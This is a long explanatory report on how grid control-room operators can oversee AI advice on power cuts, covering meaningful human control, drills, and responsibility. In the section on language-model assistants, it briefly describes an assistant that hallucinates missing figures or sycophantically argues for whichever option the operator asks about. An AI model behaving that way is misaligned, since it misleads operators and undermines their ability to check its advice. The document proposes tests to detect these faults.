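In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a more thorough alternative to recommendations, called evaluative AI. The software may filter out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to make a recommendation. The person picks an option to examine, and the software supplies the evidence for and against it. Miller wants people to rely on evidence instead of recommendations, and to control what they explore.

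Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tried this on members of the public, who judged from six features whether a house had a low, medium or high price. For each feature, the software calculated

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | option) / P(feature | all other options)].

If a new kitchen is four times as common in expensive houses as in others, its weight, which is the logarithm of that ratio, is positive and counts towards a high price. If it is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero, so the kitchen doesn't affect the estimate. An operator could use the same calculation to judge whether a line is overloaded or a sensor has failed. She can't use it to decide whether to cut North or South, because that isn't a question of fact. The "evidence" for that kind of choice has to be the consequences of each option.

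One group in the experiment saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. When the prediction was wrong, 74 per cent of answers in the first group matched it, against 53 per cent in the second. When it was right, 18 per cent of answers in the first group differed from it, against 24 per cent in the second. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

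This is a good trade only if wrong advice is common or very harmful. Suppose operators using software that is right 95 per cent of the time reacted as these participants did. Over 2,000 decisions, showing evidence for every option would stop them following about 21 wrong recommendations but lead them to reject about 126 more right ones. The trade would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice were at least about six times as harmful as rejecting right advice, as it easily could be for a regional blackout.

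Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people click to see evidence for and against. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence took 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation. Their estimates were no more accurate, and only 63 per cent of that group opened the evidence every time.

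The results may differ because Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz put it behind buttons. His software was also little better at the task than the participants, so it could help them less. Kornowicz's result deserves some weight, since Miller helped run the study that supports his own idea. Neither experiment involved experts or an emergency. A company could reasonably conclude that it should show evidence on the main screen and make sure the evidence is correct. Le and colleagues report that the evidence for one house pointed to the wrong price, and every participant who saw evidence for all the options followed it.

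### How GridOptions generates its plans

TenneT's GridOptions tool applies evaluative AI in a real control room. It looks for ways to reconfigure substations so that current flows around an overloaded line and nobody loses power. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the first version worked, for a part of the Dutch grid with nine controllable substations:

1. It estimates the flows for every permitted configuration at each time step of the next day, both with the grid intact and after the loss of any one element.
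2. It keeps configurations that stay within the safety limits, preferring those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It draws many random sets of weights for objectives such as low line loading and little switching, and finds the best sequences of configurations for each set.
4. It groups these plans by the substations they would switch and takes a few from each group, including the best on each objective.
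5. It checks the remaining 20 to 30 plans with a full power-flow calculation and displays them in a table.

With many sets of weights, TenneT doesn't have to decide beforehand how much an extra switching action matters. The grouping keeps the table from filling up with 30 versions of one plan. The operator then chooses, and she can consider information the software didn't have when it made the calculation.

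A company that copied this method for load shedding could still miss a good option. In the board's exercise, no set of weights ranked the two-hour split ahead of both four-hour cuts, so choosing weights at random would never have put it first. GridOptions reduces this risk by also keeping several runners-up for each set of weights.

TenneT avoids advice that operators can only accept or reject because it makes little use of what they know. In their later user study, Viebahn and colleagues argue that evidence about a range of options draws on operators' expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but their study, which included no poor plans, didn't test it. The tool scored 92 out of 100 for usability, with almost no reported workload, but those ratings came from three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked because they used it well. All eight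 users rated their trust, which averaged a more moderate 69.

Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it, so a new set of plans every day risked overloading them. The full calculation could also keep them waiting too long. In its first deployment, TenneT therefore used a fixed shortlist, which it would update perhaps once a month after going through new plans with the operators.

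Operators can also help shorten the list. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators proposed configurations and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints on the software. This removes plans that nobody would carry out, but it could also remove good ones that operators refuse only because they are new. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) keep line loading and the number of switching actions as separate objectives, so that operators can still see the trade-off between them.

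### Fewer options as time runs out

An operator with five minutes can't compare 30 plans. Koster and colleagues propose changing the form of the advice as the deadline approaches. A day ahead, when weather forecasts disagree, the operator and the software would develop a family of plans for each forecast. Within the day, they would settle on a set of measures she can add one by one if an overload gets worse. After a sudden outage, the aim is a single plan she can adopt at once.

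She would first look at the plans already prepared for losing the line, then ask for that plan, and the software would show her the trade-offs in its results. Koster and colleagues want her to be able to lock part of a plan and have the software work out the rest, which GridOptions did not allow. They also list problems in designing a screen for this, such as how to keep track of dozens of earlier results and how to tell when a change in the grid has made a plan obsolete. They drew on two sessions with TenneT operators for these proposals, which they have not yet tested.

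The idea suits the fictional company because its winter shortages often show up in the afternoon forecast. The operator could compare North and South at three o'clock, without time pressure. If the line then fails at six, the advice can refer to a plan she has already considered.

Screen design matters too. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes problems in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Several participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion straight away. Others tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. One participant meant to close a window but pressed the emergency shutdown, because both buttons were blue. The load-shedding software should at least indicate which step of the written procedure its advice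 replaces.

### Explanations, confidence and forced pauses

In the experiments that Le and colleagues review, explanations mostly made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. Teams of people and AI therefore did better with explanations when the AI was correct and worse when it was wrong. Explanations are supposed to help the operator catch errors by showing her what the advice is based on, but an explanation of a wrong answer can still sound sensible, and many people only skim it.

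Evidence from control rooms is limited. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) examined 25 recent studies on explanations, trust or situational awareness in detail. Only seven covered explanations, and only 11 involved users in an assessment.

Explanations also take time. Kornowicz's participants spent 41 seconds on an estimate when they saw only a recommendation and 57 seconds when the recommendation came with evidence, but their estimates were no more accurate. At that rate, an operator who reads explanations for six recommendations loses more than a minute and a half. A short explanation that she can check, such as "line 2 reaches its limit at 18:52", is more useful to her than a complete one that includes items she can't check, such as "demand pattern: 0.41".

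Displaying the AI's confidence can help an operator decide which advice to check, but only if the figure is calibrated, so that advice marked 90 per cent is right nine times out of ten. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw a recommendation only if the AI was more likely than they were to be right about that case. He also cites an experiment in which showing a short set of likely answers instead of a single one improved accuracy. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for grid control rooms that alerts operators early when the AI's confidence is low, so that they have time to take over.

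The operator can read a percentage in a second, but she may misunderstand it. SAPEA warns that models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and the figure may also refer to less than she thinks. If the screen reads "Cut North, 92%", the 92% is probably the chance that cutting 60 MW will protect the line. A percentage can't express whether North ought to bear the cut.

Forced pauses make people think before they see the advice. Le and colleagues describe three versions, in which users have to ask for the recommendation, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These measures reduce over-reliance, but people take longer and trust the software less. Kornowicz adds that in one such experiment, over-reliance fell but overall performance did not improve. In studies, radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion were less likely to use that opinion, even when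 the AI was more accurate. The experiments behind these findings date from 2021 and 2022, so they are weak evidence of how operators would react to current software.

A 30-second wait would use up a tenth of the operator's five minutes. But the company's software already needs two minutes to compute its recommendation, and she could use that time to write down which area she would cut and why. This would add no delay, and the company could later use her note to check whether the advice changed her mind. It should not require the note if she is busy on the phone to a hospital.

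### Asking an assistant

A language-model assistant lets the operator type a question instead of searching through screens. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either an assistant of this kind or a dashboard of charts and tables for three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. People with the assistant reported less mental workload and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became harder. Neither tool was consistently more accurate, and participants did not prefer the assistant as the only basis for later decisions.

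A likely reason is that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while a conversation gives them one answer at a time, so the user has to remember earlier figures to compare them. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two. The data in their tasks stayed the same while people worked, but in an emergency, an answer from three minutes ago may already be wrong. It will still be on the screen, worded confidently.

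Fluent writing also hides missing data. If nobody has recorded how long the batteries in South last, a table will have an empty cell, but an assistant may hallucinate a figure. The company can reduce this risk by having the assistant display each figure exactly as it appears in the control system, with its source and time, and show clearly when a figure is missing.

An assistant that tends to agree with the operator causes a different problem. Suppose she asks whether South is the safer cut, and the assistant gives her three reasons why it is. If it would also have given her three reasons for North had she asked about North, she has learned nothing, but she is now more confident. The company can test for this by asking about the same situation twice, with the question worded to favour South once and North once. If the assistant changes its recommendation in 30 out of 200 pairs, at least 30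 of its answers must be wrong. A button that sends a neutrally worded question would help and save her typing.

The assistant's agreement with her does the most harm when its job is to criticise her plan. The company should leave that criticism to fixed checks on line limits and battery life, which give the same result however she words the plan. The assistant can then explain the results in plain language.

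### The same recommendation on two screens

On another January evening, the company has to cut 60 MW for two hours, and a damaged switch makes it impossible to change areas halfway. Since equal turns are impossible, the approved rule is to cut the area that has had the fewest hours without power this winter. The software recommends North. One version of the screen reads:

> Cut North, 60 MW, 18:50 to 20:50. Confidence 92%. Accept or reject?

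The other version gives the same recommendation with the consequences of both options, using the figures from the board's exercise:

| | North (recommended under the approved rule) | South |
|---|---|---|
| Hours without power this winter (records to 9 January) | 0 | 2 |
| People | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Registered users of medical equipment | 40 | 200 |
| Shortest battery life on record | 3 hours | 3 hours |
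| Economic loss | €2.4 million | €0.96 million |

Last night, 13 January, a storm cut off North for three hours. The records don't include the outage yet, but the operator was on duty and remembers it. North has had three hours without power and South two, so the rule favours South and the recommendation is wrong.

On the first screen, she would notice the area, the time and the high confidence figure, none of which relates to last night. On the second, she would probably notice the zero or the date beside it and realise what was missing.

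She would also notice that cutting North costs €1.44 million more. The regulator has approved a rule that ignores this difference, but seeing the figures may lead her to weigh them again and lose a minute. She might even cut South because it is cheaper. That would be the right area tonight, but on an evening with complete records the same choice would break the rule.

A third version would fit on one line: "Cut North, which has had 0 hours without power this winter against 2 in South (records to 9 January)." She could read it in a few seconds, and it contains the fact she needs to correct. This version wouldn't help her spot a mistake in the medical register, so she should also see the full table, preferably in the afternoon, when she has time to ask questions.

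## Giving operators a real power to refuse

When the software wrongly recommended cutting North, the operator could correct it because she remembered the previous night's storm. A colleague just back from holiday would have had the same Reject button but no reason to press it. The fictional company tells its regulator that a person approves every power cut, which would be true with either of them on duty, even though the colleague could not have prevented the mistake.

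### Meaningful human control

The colleague lacks what philosophers call meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people must keep such control but had no detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may be able to press a button and still lack the information, options or understanding to influence what matters.

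Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On that theory, someone is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. An agoraphobic may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but still be unable to leave the house, so the process that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a person and her software together as one such process and set two conditions for it.

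The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Producing the right answer isn't sufficient. For example, one image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had only learned that photographs of wolves usually contain snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

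Load-shedding software could have the same fault. Suppose it never cuts off the hospital, but only because it spares every site that draws more than 2 MW. If the hospital moves its intensive-care patients to a clinic that draws 0.5 MW, the software will cut off the clinic. The company can test for this fault in a simulator by moving the patients, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

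The tracking condition doesn't require software to respond to the operator's own reasons. Software that follows the rule the regulator approved can meet the condition even when she would have preferred another rule. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the board chose to cut off the poorest district every time, it would have meaningful control over software that carried out that choice, but the choice would still be wrong.

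*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a later refinement that separates immediate reasons from more distant ones. The operator's immediate reason is to take 60 MW off an overloaded line, and her more distant reason is to keep the region supplied. If software removes the 60 MW by cutting off a gas compressor, it responds perfectly to her immediate reason but defeats the more distant one.

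The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that outage records arrive several days late, but assumes that operators will allow for the delay. The operator knows that she will have to answer for the cut, but believes the records are current. Although both are conscientious, neither has both kinds of understanding, so the system fails the condition and is outside meaningful human control.

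Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. The operator could do the same at the start of her shift by checking the date of the outage records and the state of her phone lines. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible, and the supplier would fail in that duty if the screen showed no dates.

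### What a refusal needs

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues note that these two conditions still don't specify which properties a system should have. One way to find out is to suppose that the software has wrongly recommended North and trace what must happen before the operator can stop it.

Before an operator can refuse a recommendation, she must come across a fact that conflicts with it. If everything on her screen comes from the database behind the recommendation, checking one against the other will only repeat any error in the data. She needs an independent source, such as the control-room logbook, a raw meter reading or a field crew on the phone. Independent sources matter for value judgements too. Studies of judges, law students and members of the public, which Green reviews in an article discussed below, suggest that people give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises, often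 without realising it.

She must also have the skill and time to understand what the fact means. The company could train her partly on cases in which the software is known to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. That training should include working out a cut without the software, because an operator who can't do so has little basis for rejecting the one it proposes.

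An operator's refusal must change what happens. If only the duty manager may overrule the software, and he takes three minutes to answer his phone, a "reject" button on her screen doesn't give her real authority to refuse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call an option that makes no real difference a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from one that is real but unattractive, such as stopping a whole production line for no good reason.

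The authority to refuse is of little use without a workable alternative. If the software has tested only the cut in North and needs two minutes to test another, refusing may mean losing the region, so the operator will probably accept even a recommendation she thinks is unfair. The software should test a second plan along with the first and have it ready to carry out.

Finally, she must be able to refuse without harming her career. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may accept bad advice because they doubt they could explain rejecting it. The company board's rule has this weakness because it requires a record and a call to the duty manager when the operator departs from the approved order, but nothing when she follows it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a remedy, requiring a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.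 One line would be enough in both cases, and she could write it after the emergency.

The company should also leave the number of overrides out of the operator's appraisal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. An override is reasonable if the facts available to her supported it, even if the software turns out to have been right. The next section discusses who should answer for the damage in such a case.

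Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list by asking when a person can reliably reduce a risk. She needs the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A list of procedures would miss the need for self-control. An operator whose shift is so dull that her attention inevitably wanders cannot oversee anything, however much authority she has.

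### When the check takes longer than the emergency allows

Suppose a line will disconnect in ten minutes and the software has its recommendation ready at once. Confirming that the measurements are current takes one minute, switching takes four, and the company wants one minute in reserve. That leaves the operator four minutes to judge the advice:

10 − 1 − 4 − 1 = 4.

A full independent check takes six minutes. If the operator does it, she will finish at minute seven and complete the switching at minute eleven, one minute after the line has disconnected, so telling her to be more careful won't help.

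| Response | Confirming data | Checking before the cut | Switching | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check by one person | 1 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Shorter check | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Full check divided between two people | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Cut authorised in advance | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The company can shorten the check. If the full check has six steps of a minute each, the company can use past incidents and drills to find the three that would have caught the most errors. Operators might then miss the same kinds of error every time, but the company can reduce this risk by moving the other three steps to the afternoon, when the operator can look up battery lives and protected sites for any area she might have to cut that evening.

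Two operators could also share the full check, with half a minute to compare results. But in the flight experiments described earlier, crews of two missed as many problems as people working alone, so a second operator may not catch more. Giving each operator different steps might help, but the company would have to test it.

Alternatively, people can make the decision before the emergency. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish four ways of overseeing AI in critical infrastructure: full automation, a person in the loop, a person on the loop, and a "human-in-command" mode, in which people set the goals, limits and thresholds within which the AI operates. They would automate balancing that takes milliseconds, because people are too slow for it, and would require human approval for high-consequence steps such as restoring service. A ten-minute emergency fits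 this scheme poorly, because the consequences are serious enough to require approval but there is too little time for a full check.

The question of whether a decision taken in summer still counts as control in January also arose in a dispute over weapons. Some critics hold that a person must decide shortly before each attack, while others think a commander can keep control by following a proper targeting procedure when deploying the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can exercise control through an earlier decision, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand what the weapon can do. By the same reasoning, the company's board can authorise a cut in advance only if its members understand how the software might get it wrong.

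The authorisation can also be brief. The board might allow the control room to cut 60 MW in whichever area the software recommends, for up to 15 minutes, without a further check. The operator would finish switching at minute five and then do her full six-minute check while the line was safe. If she found at minute eleven that the software had chosen the wrong area, she could cut South and then restore North by minute fifteen. People in North would have lost power for less than 15 minutes, and she would have decided herself which area went without power for the remaining hours.

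This works because most of the harm from a power cut builds up over time. It would not work if the harm began at once, as at a hospital whose own generator has failed, or if the recommended cut didn't relieve the line. The operator might also be reluctant to undo something she had just done.

Where none of these arrangements is possible, the company should admit that the operator isn't really deciding. It should treat the cut as automated, relabel the Approve button "Acknowledge", and tell the regulator. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The admission would be embarrassing, but it would lead the company to spend money on safer software instead of faster approvals. It might also change the company's legal duties, which a later section covers.

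### Whether oversight excuses bad software

A company that can say "a person always approves" may feel less need to fix its software. Green (2021) makes this the centre of his case against human oversight policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policy documents, most of them laws or bills, and also found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often reject algorithmic advice, but typically to detain defendants whom the software recommended for release.

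The other flaw is that the promise of oversight makes poor software acceptable. Its sellers can advertise it as better than human judgement, then answer critics by pointing out that a human has the final say. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on whoever used it. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the officers. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that if people don't trust software to work without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

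The late outage records show how this could happen in a control room. Each time an operator remembers a recent storm and rejects the advice, managers can count it as a success for human oversight without having to correct the records. The fault is then still there when an operator who doesn't remember the storm is on duty.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and researchers are learning which conditions help them do so. Green himself cites a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But listing the conditions for effective oversight doesn't show that any particular control room meets them.

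His examples also come mainly from courts, police forces and welfare offices. A grid operator who reroutes power can see within minutes whether the current on a line has fallen, and a judge rarely gets feedback like that. His pessimism may therefore be too strong for switching decisions. It is harder to dismiss for the choice between North and South, because the operator gets no such feedback on whether she chose fairly.

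Gaube and colleagues offer a better answer to the objection that oversight leaves flaws uncorrected. They argue that the person who monitors individual outputs should be only one layer of oversight. Others should watch the system's results over weeks and be able to redesign or retrain it, while compliance staff enforce the rules. Overrides would then serve as fault reports, and the company could, for instance, bar the software from recommending an area after two justified overrides with the same cause, until someone has removed that cause.

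That still leaves Green's objection that even perfect oversight can make an unjust system easier to defend. If the approved weights are unfair, an operator who catches every calculation error will only apply them more reliably. Her power to refuse can't replace public approval of the priorities.

Green still wants algorithms to be supervised. Before adopting one, a public agency would have to show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed human oversight. The agency would then need public approval. Green's critics could accept most of this, since they also want oversight that works, but the evidence is hard to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

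### Losing the skills that refusal depends on

An operator who can refuse today may be less able to after several years with the software. Green draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". A company usually automates a task because the machine does it better than people, and then asks them to supervise the machine. Judging whether an answer is right can be harder than producing one, so the operator's new job may be harder than her old one. Her skills also deteriorate because she no longer does the work.

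Suppose an operator used to resolve 20 overloads by hand each winter. Software now resolves the 18 easiest, so she practises only on the two hardest. Those are the cases in which she most needs the experience that the other 18 gave her. This could happen even if the software's average performance is excellent.

The evidence that using AI erodes skill in crisis work is suggestive at best. SAPEA cites a 2025 paper by Crowston and Bolici for the concern that over-reliance on language models can erode critical thinking and, over time, users' skills and awareness of the situation. In the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, participants with AI advice scored lower on questions about what was happening, but that difference was within a single session, so it can't show that anyone lost a skill.

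There is also evidence that software can free people for more demanding work. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used AI tools to draft plans and to check whether the assumptions behind them still held. According to SAPEA, this spared responders much of the detailed reworking of plans, so they could compare more scenarios and concentrate on whether the response was effective. The account doesn't measure how well they could have planned without the tools.

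Operators could also lose moral judgement, not only technical skill. This is the moral deskilling mentioned earlier, an idea SAPEA takes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. SAPEA treats it as a possibility and cites no experiment in which crisis managers became worse at moral decisions. Green mentions research in which automation weakened operators' sense of control and responsibility, which makes the idea more plausible but doesn't establish it.

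Software can spare an operator from weighing patients against lost production, but so can a printed rota or any other rule that settles in advance which area goes first. The company has good reasons for such a rule, but it still relies on the operator to recognise when following it would defeat its purpose. She can practise this in exercises where the rule gives a bad result, if her colleagues then discuss her reasons as well as whether she found the right switch.

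### Testing operators and software together

To settle these doubts, the company has to run its own drills with the software, the operator and the duty manager together. Testing the software and the operators separately isn't enough, and published research doesn't provide the answer either. SAPEA suggests stress-testing AI forecasts with scenarios, but the gap it found in the evidence on human control, noted earlier, remains.

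Some drills should include wrong advice caused by realistic faults, such as a late outage record, a generator wrongly listed as working, or a power cut planned without accounting for a gas compressor. The drill should continue after the operator presses Reject, so the company can also check whether the alternative is ready and the switching finishes in time.

The company should repeat these drills under stress. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, people under stress make more misjudgements, attend to less and tolerate less complexity. An unannounced drill near the end of a night shift, with phones ringing and a second fault developing, is therefore a better test than one held on a quiet morning in the training room. The company would need about 140 drills with planted errors under stress, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that stress raises the share of missed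 errors from 5 to 15 per cent. Fewer drills could still reveal a very large effect.

In other drills, trainers should tamper with part of the data. They can freeze a meter at its last value and see whether anyone notices, or remove the medical register and see whether the software still displays a confident ranking. They should also switch the software off and time the operator as she works out a cut by hand. If the company recorded these times before it introduced the software, it can tell whether her skill has declined. If it didn't, it should start recording them now.

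A perfect record in such drills proves less than it seems to. Suppose operators catch the error in all 60 drills that contain one. If they really miss a share *p* of errors, and the drills are independent, the probability of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The largest value of *p* that the company can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

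Operators who miss about 5 per cent of errors could therefore produce 60 perfect drills by luck. To rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, the company would need 299 drills without a miss. A single miss in 60 would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from about 5 per cent to nearly 8.

The 5 per cent miss rate applies only when the advice is wrong. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, operators would follow a wrong one about once in 400 recommendations. That might be acceptable for a two-hour power cut in the wrong area, but not for a mistake that could black out the region.

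The drills may not be independent either. If 12 operators do five each, and each operator tends to catch every fault or none, the 60 drills provide little more information than 12 would. In the extreme case, where each operator always catches all or none, the upper limit would be 22 per cent. Reusing the same planted fault causes a similar problem, since operators will recognise it.

An operator can also get a perfect score by rejecting all advice. The company therefore needs drills with correct advice and should count how often she rejects it, because accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice both affect whether her review improves the result, as calculated in an earlier section. If one drill in four contains incorrect advice, 60 such drills require 240 in total, or 20 for each of the 12 operators. At two drills a month per operator, that would take ten months.

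The trainers should ask operators how much control they felt they had and compare the answers with what they did. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with measurements of behaviour in this way for drivers of partly automated cars. In a control room, trainers could use this method to identify an operator who felt fully in charge but accepted every planted error, or one who caught every error but felt that she wasn't allowed to object.

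The company should decide before the drills begin which results would lead it to change the arrangement. For instance, it could stop the software from recommending an area if operators miss more than three of the 60 errors, or if more than one refusal in 20 comes too late. If it waits until the results are in, managers who have already paid for the software may find a reason to excuse poor results.

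## Assigning responsibility for advised decisions

One evening in February, the fictional company has to cut 60 MW again. Under the approved rule, North and South will each go two hours without power, and the software recommends starting with South. The operator has four minutes to judge the recommendation. Her screen shows that every registered battery in South lasts at least three hours, so she approves the cut, which begins at 18:50. Fifty minutes later a man's ventilator stops, and he dies. A local fault had cut power to his street for most of the afternoon, and his battery had only partly recharged.

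The advice was wrong, since starting with North would have given the battery time to recharge. The software had no record of the afternoon's fault because outage records were still reaching it days late. Four other people might have prevented the death:

- The supplier's engineer knew about the delay but assumed that operators would allow for it.
- The company's operations manager learned of it in January, after it had caused a wrong recommendation, but put off the repair until spring.
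- The duty manager had heard about the local fault but didn't mention it when the operator's shift began.
- An official at the regulator approved the rule without asking how old the data behind it might be.

### What "responsible" can mean

The operator was causally responsible, because the man would have lived if she hadn't approved the cut. But the cable fault in his street was also a cause, so being a cause isn't enough for blame. To blame someone is to judge that they did wrong and have no good excuse. The duty to explain is less threatening than blame, and the operator has it even if she did nothing wrong, since the man's family can reasonably ask what she saw and why she agreed. The duty to prevent harm begins before any emergency and also applies to people who don't operate the equipment. The operations manager had it from the day he learned about the delay.

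If the log shows that the operator approved the decision, investigators know that she helped cause the outcome and owes an explanation, but they haven't yet shown that she deserves blame.

Blame usually requires knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) writes that a person must know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to decide freely and choose from a suitable set of alternatives.

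An operator who acts on machine advice under time pressure knows less about her decision because she depends on the facts the screen shows. The three-hour battery estimate was accurate for an ordinary day, and she had no time to phone every patient. But ignorance excuses people only when they couldn't reasonably have known better. If the screen had shown that the outage records were five days old, she would have had a reason to ask about recent faults.

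She also has less control, because she can choose only among cuts that somebody has tested and does not have time for a full check. Automation bias inclines her to agree, but that is at most a partial excuse, because she can still refuse.

In *Transcending weapon systems*, an essay on military decision support, Klaus argues that the pace of fast software can become the standard, so that colleagues put pressure on anyone who slows down to check. The essay presents no measurements, but the worry carries over easily to infrastructure emergencies, where an operator may have every right to wait two minutes and still not want to be the only one on her team who does.

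### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the idea that an operating manual transfers control of a machine from the manufacturer to the operator by stating what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down her house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

Machines that keep learning after installation make it harder to assign responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings after installation, and nobody in the building could have predicted it either. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to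 deserve blame. He argues that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

One reply is that a human expert could check each output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this for one of his examples, a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. A control room has an expert, so this objection doesn't directly apply to an AI adviser there. But Matthias also argues that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. An operator who has four minutes for a check that takes six is nearly in that position.

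The February death also fits his argument badly because the software had learned nothing unexpected. It applied a known rule to old data, and two people knew the data was old.

### Four gaps and many hands

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps, and that these gaps can arise without a machine that learns.

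- A culpability gap opens when a harm results from wrong behaviour but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from AI, and the operator may only be able to say that the software recommended South.
- A public accountability gap leaves citizens without an explanation from a public body, often because programmers and private contractors now make choices that officials used to make.
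- An active responsibility gap means that people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The engineer who assumed that operators would allow for late records is an example.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the company dismissed the operator, the family would have someone to blame but would still not know why the software started with South.

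Large organisations had culpability gaps long before AI. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, Coeckelbergh (2010) discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster and objects to the usual response of ascribing full responsibility to individuals, or to organisations treated as individuals. He argues that action in engineering is often distributed, and that people lack full control and knowledge of the consequences.

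Sharing the duty to prevent harm among many people can also weaken it. Suppose four people check for a dangerous fault, and each independently misses it one time in ten. All four will miss it only once in 10,000 cases. If each relaxes because three others are checking, and so misses it half the time, all four will miss it once in 16 cases.

Each of the five people can truthfully say that the other four could have prevented the February death, but this excuses none of them. The operations manager's fault doesn't make the engineer's any smaller, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them.

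### When the nearest person takes the blame

The public rarely accepts that nobody is to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. The term compares a human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator has limited control but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

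One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. They misunderstood the situation and put the plane into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

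Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The fictional company could make the same mistake by certifying its software on the condition that operators get four minutes to judge the advice, without testing whether that is enough.

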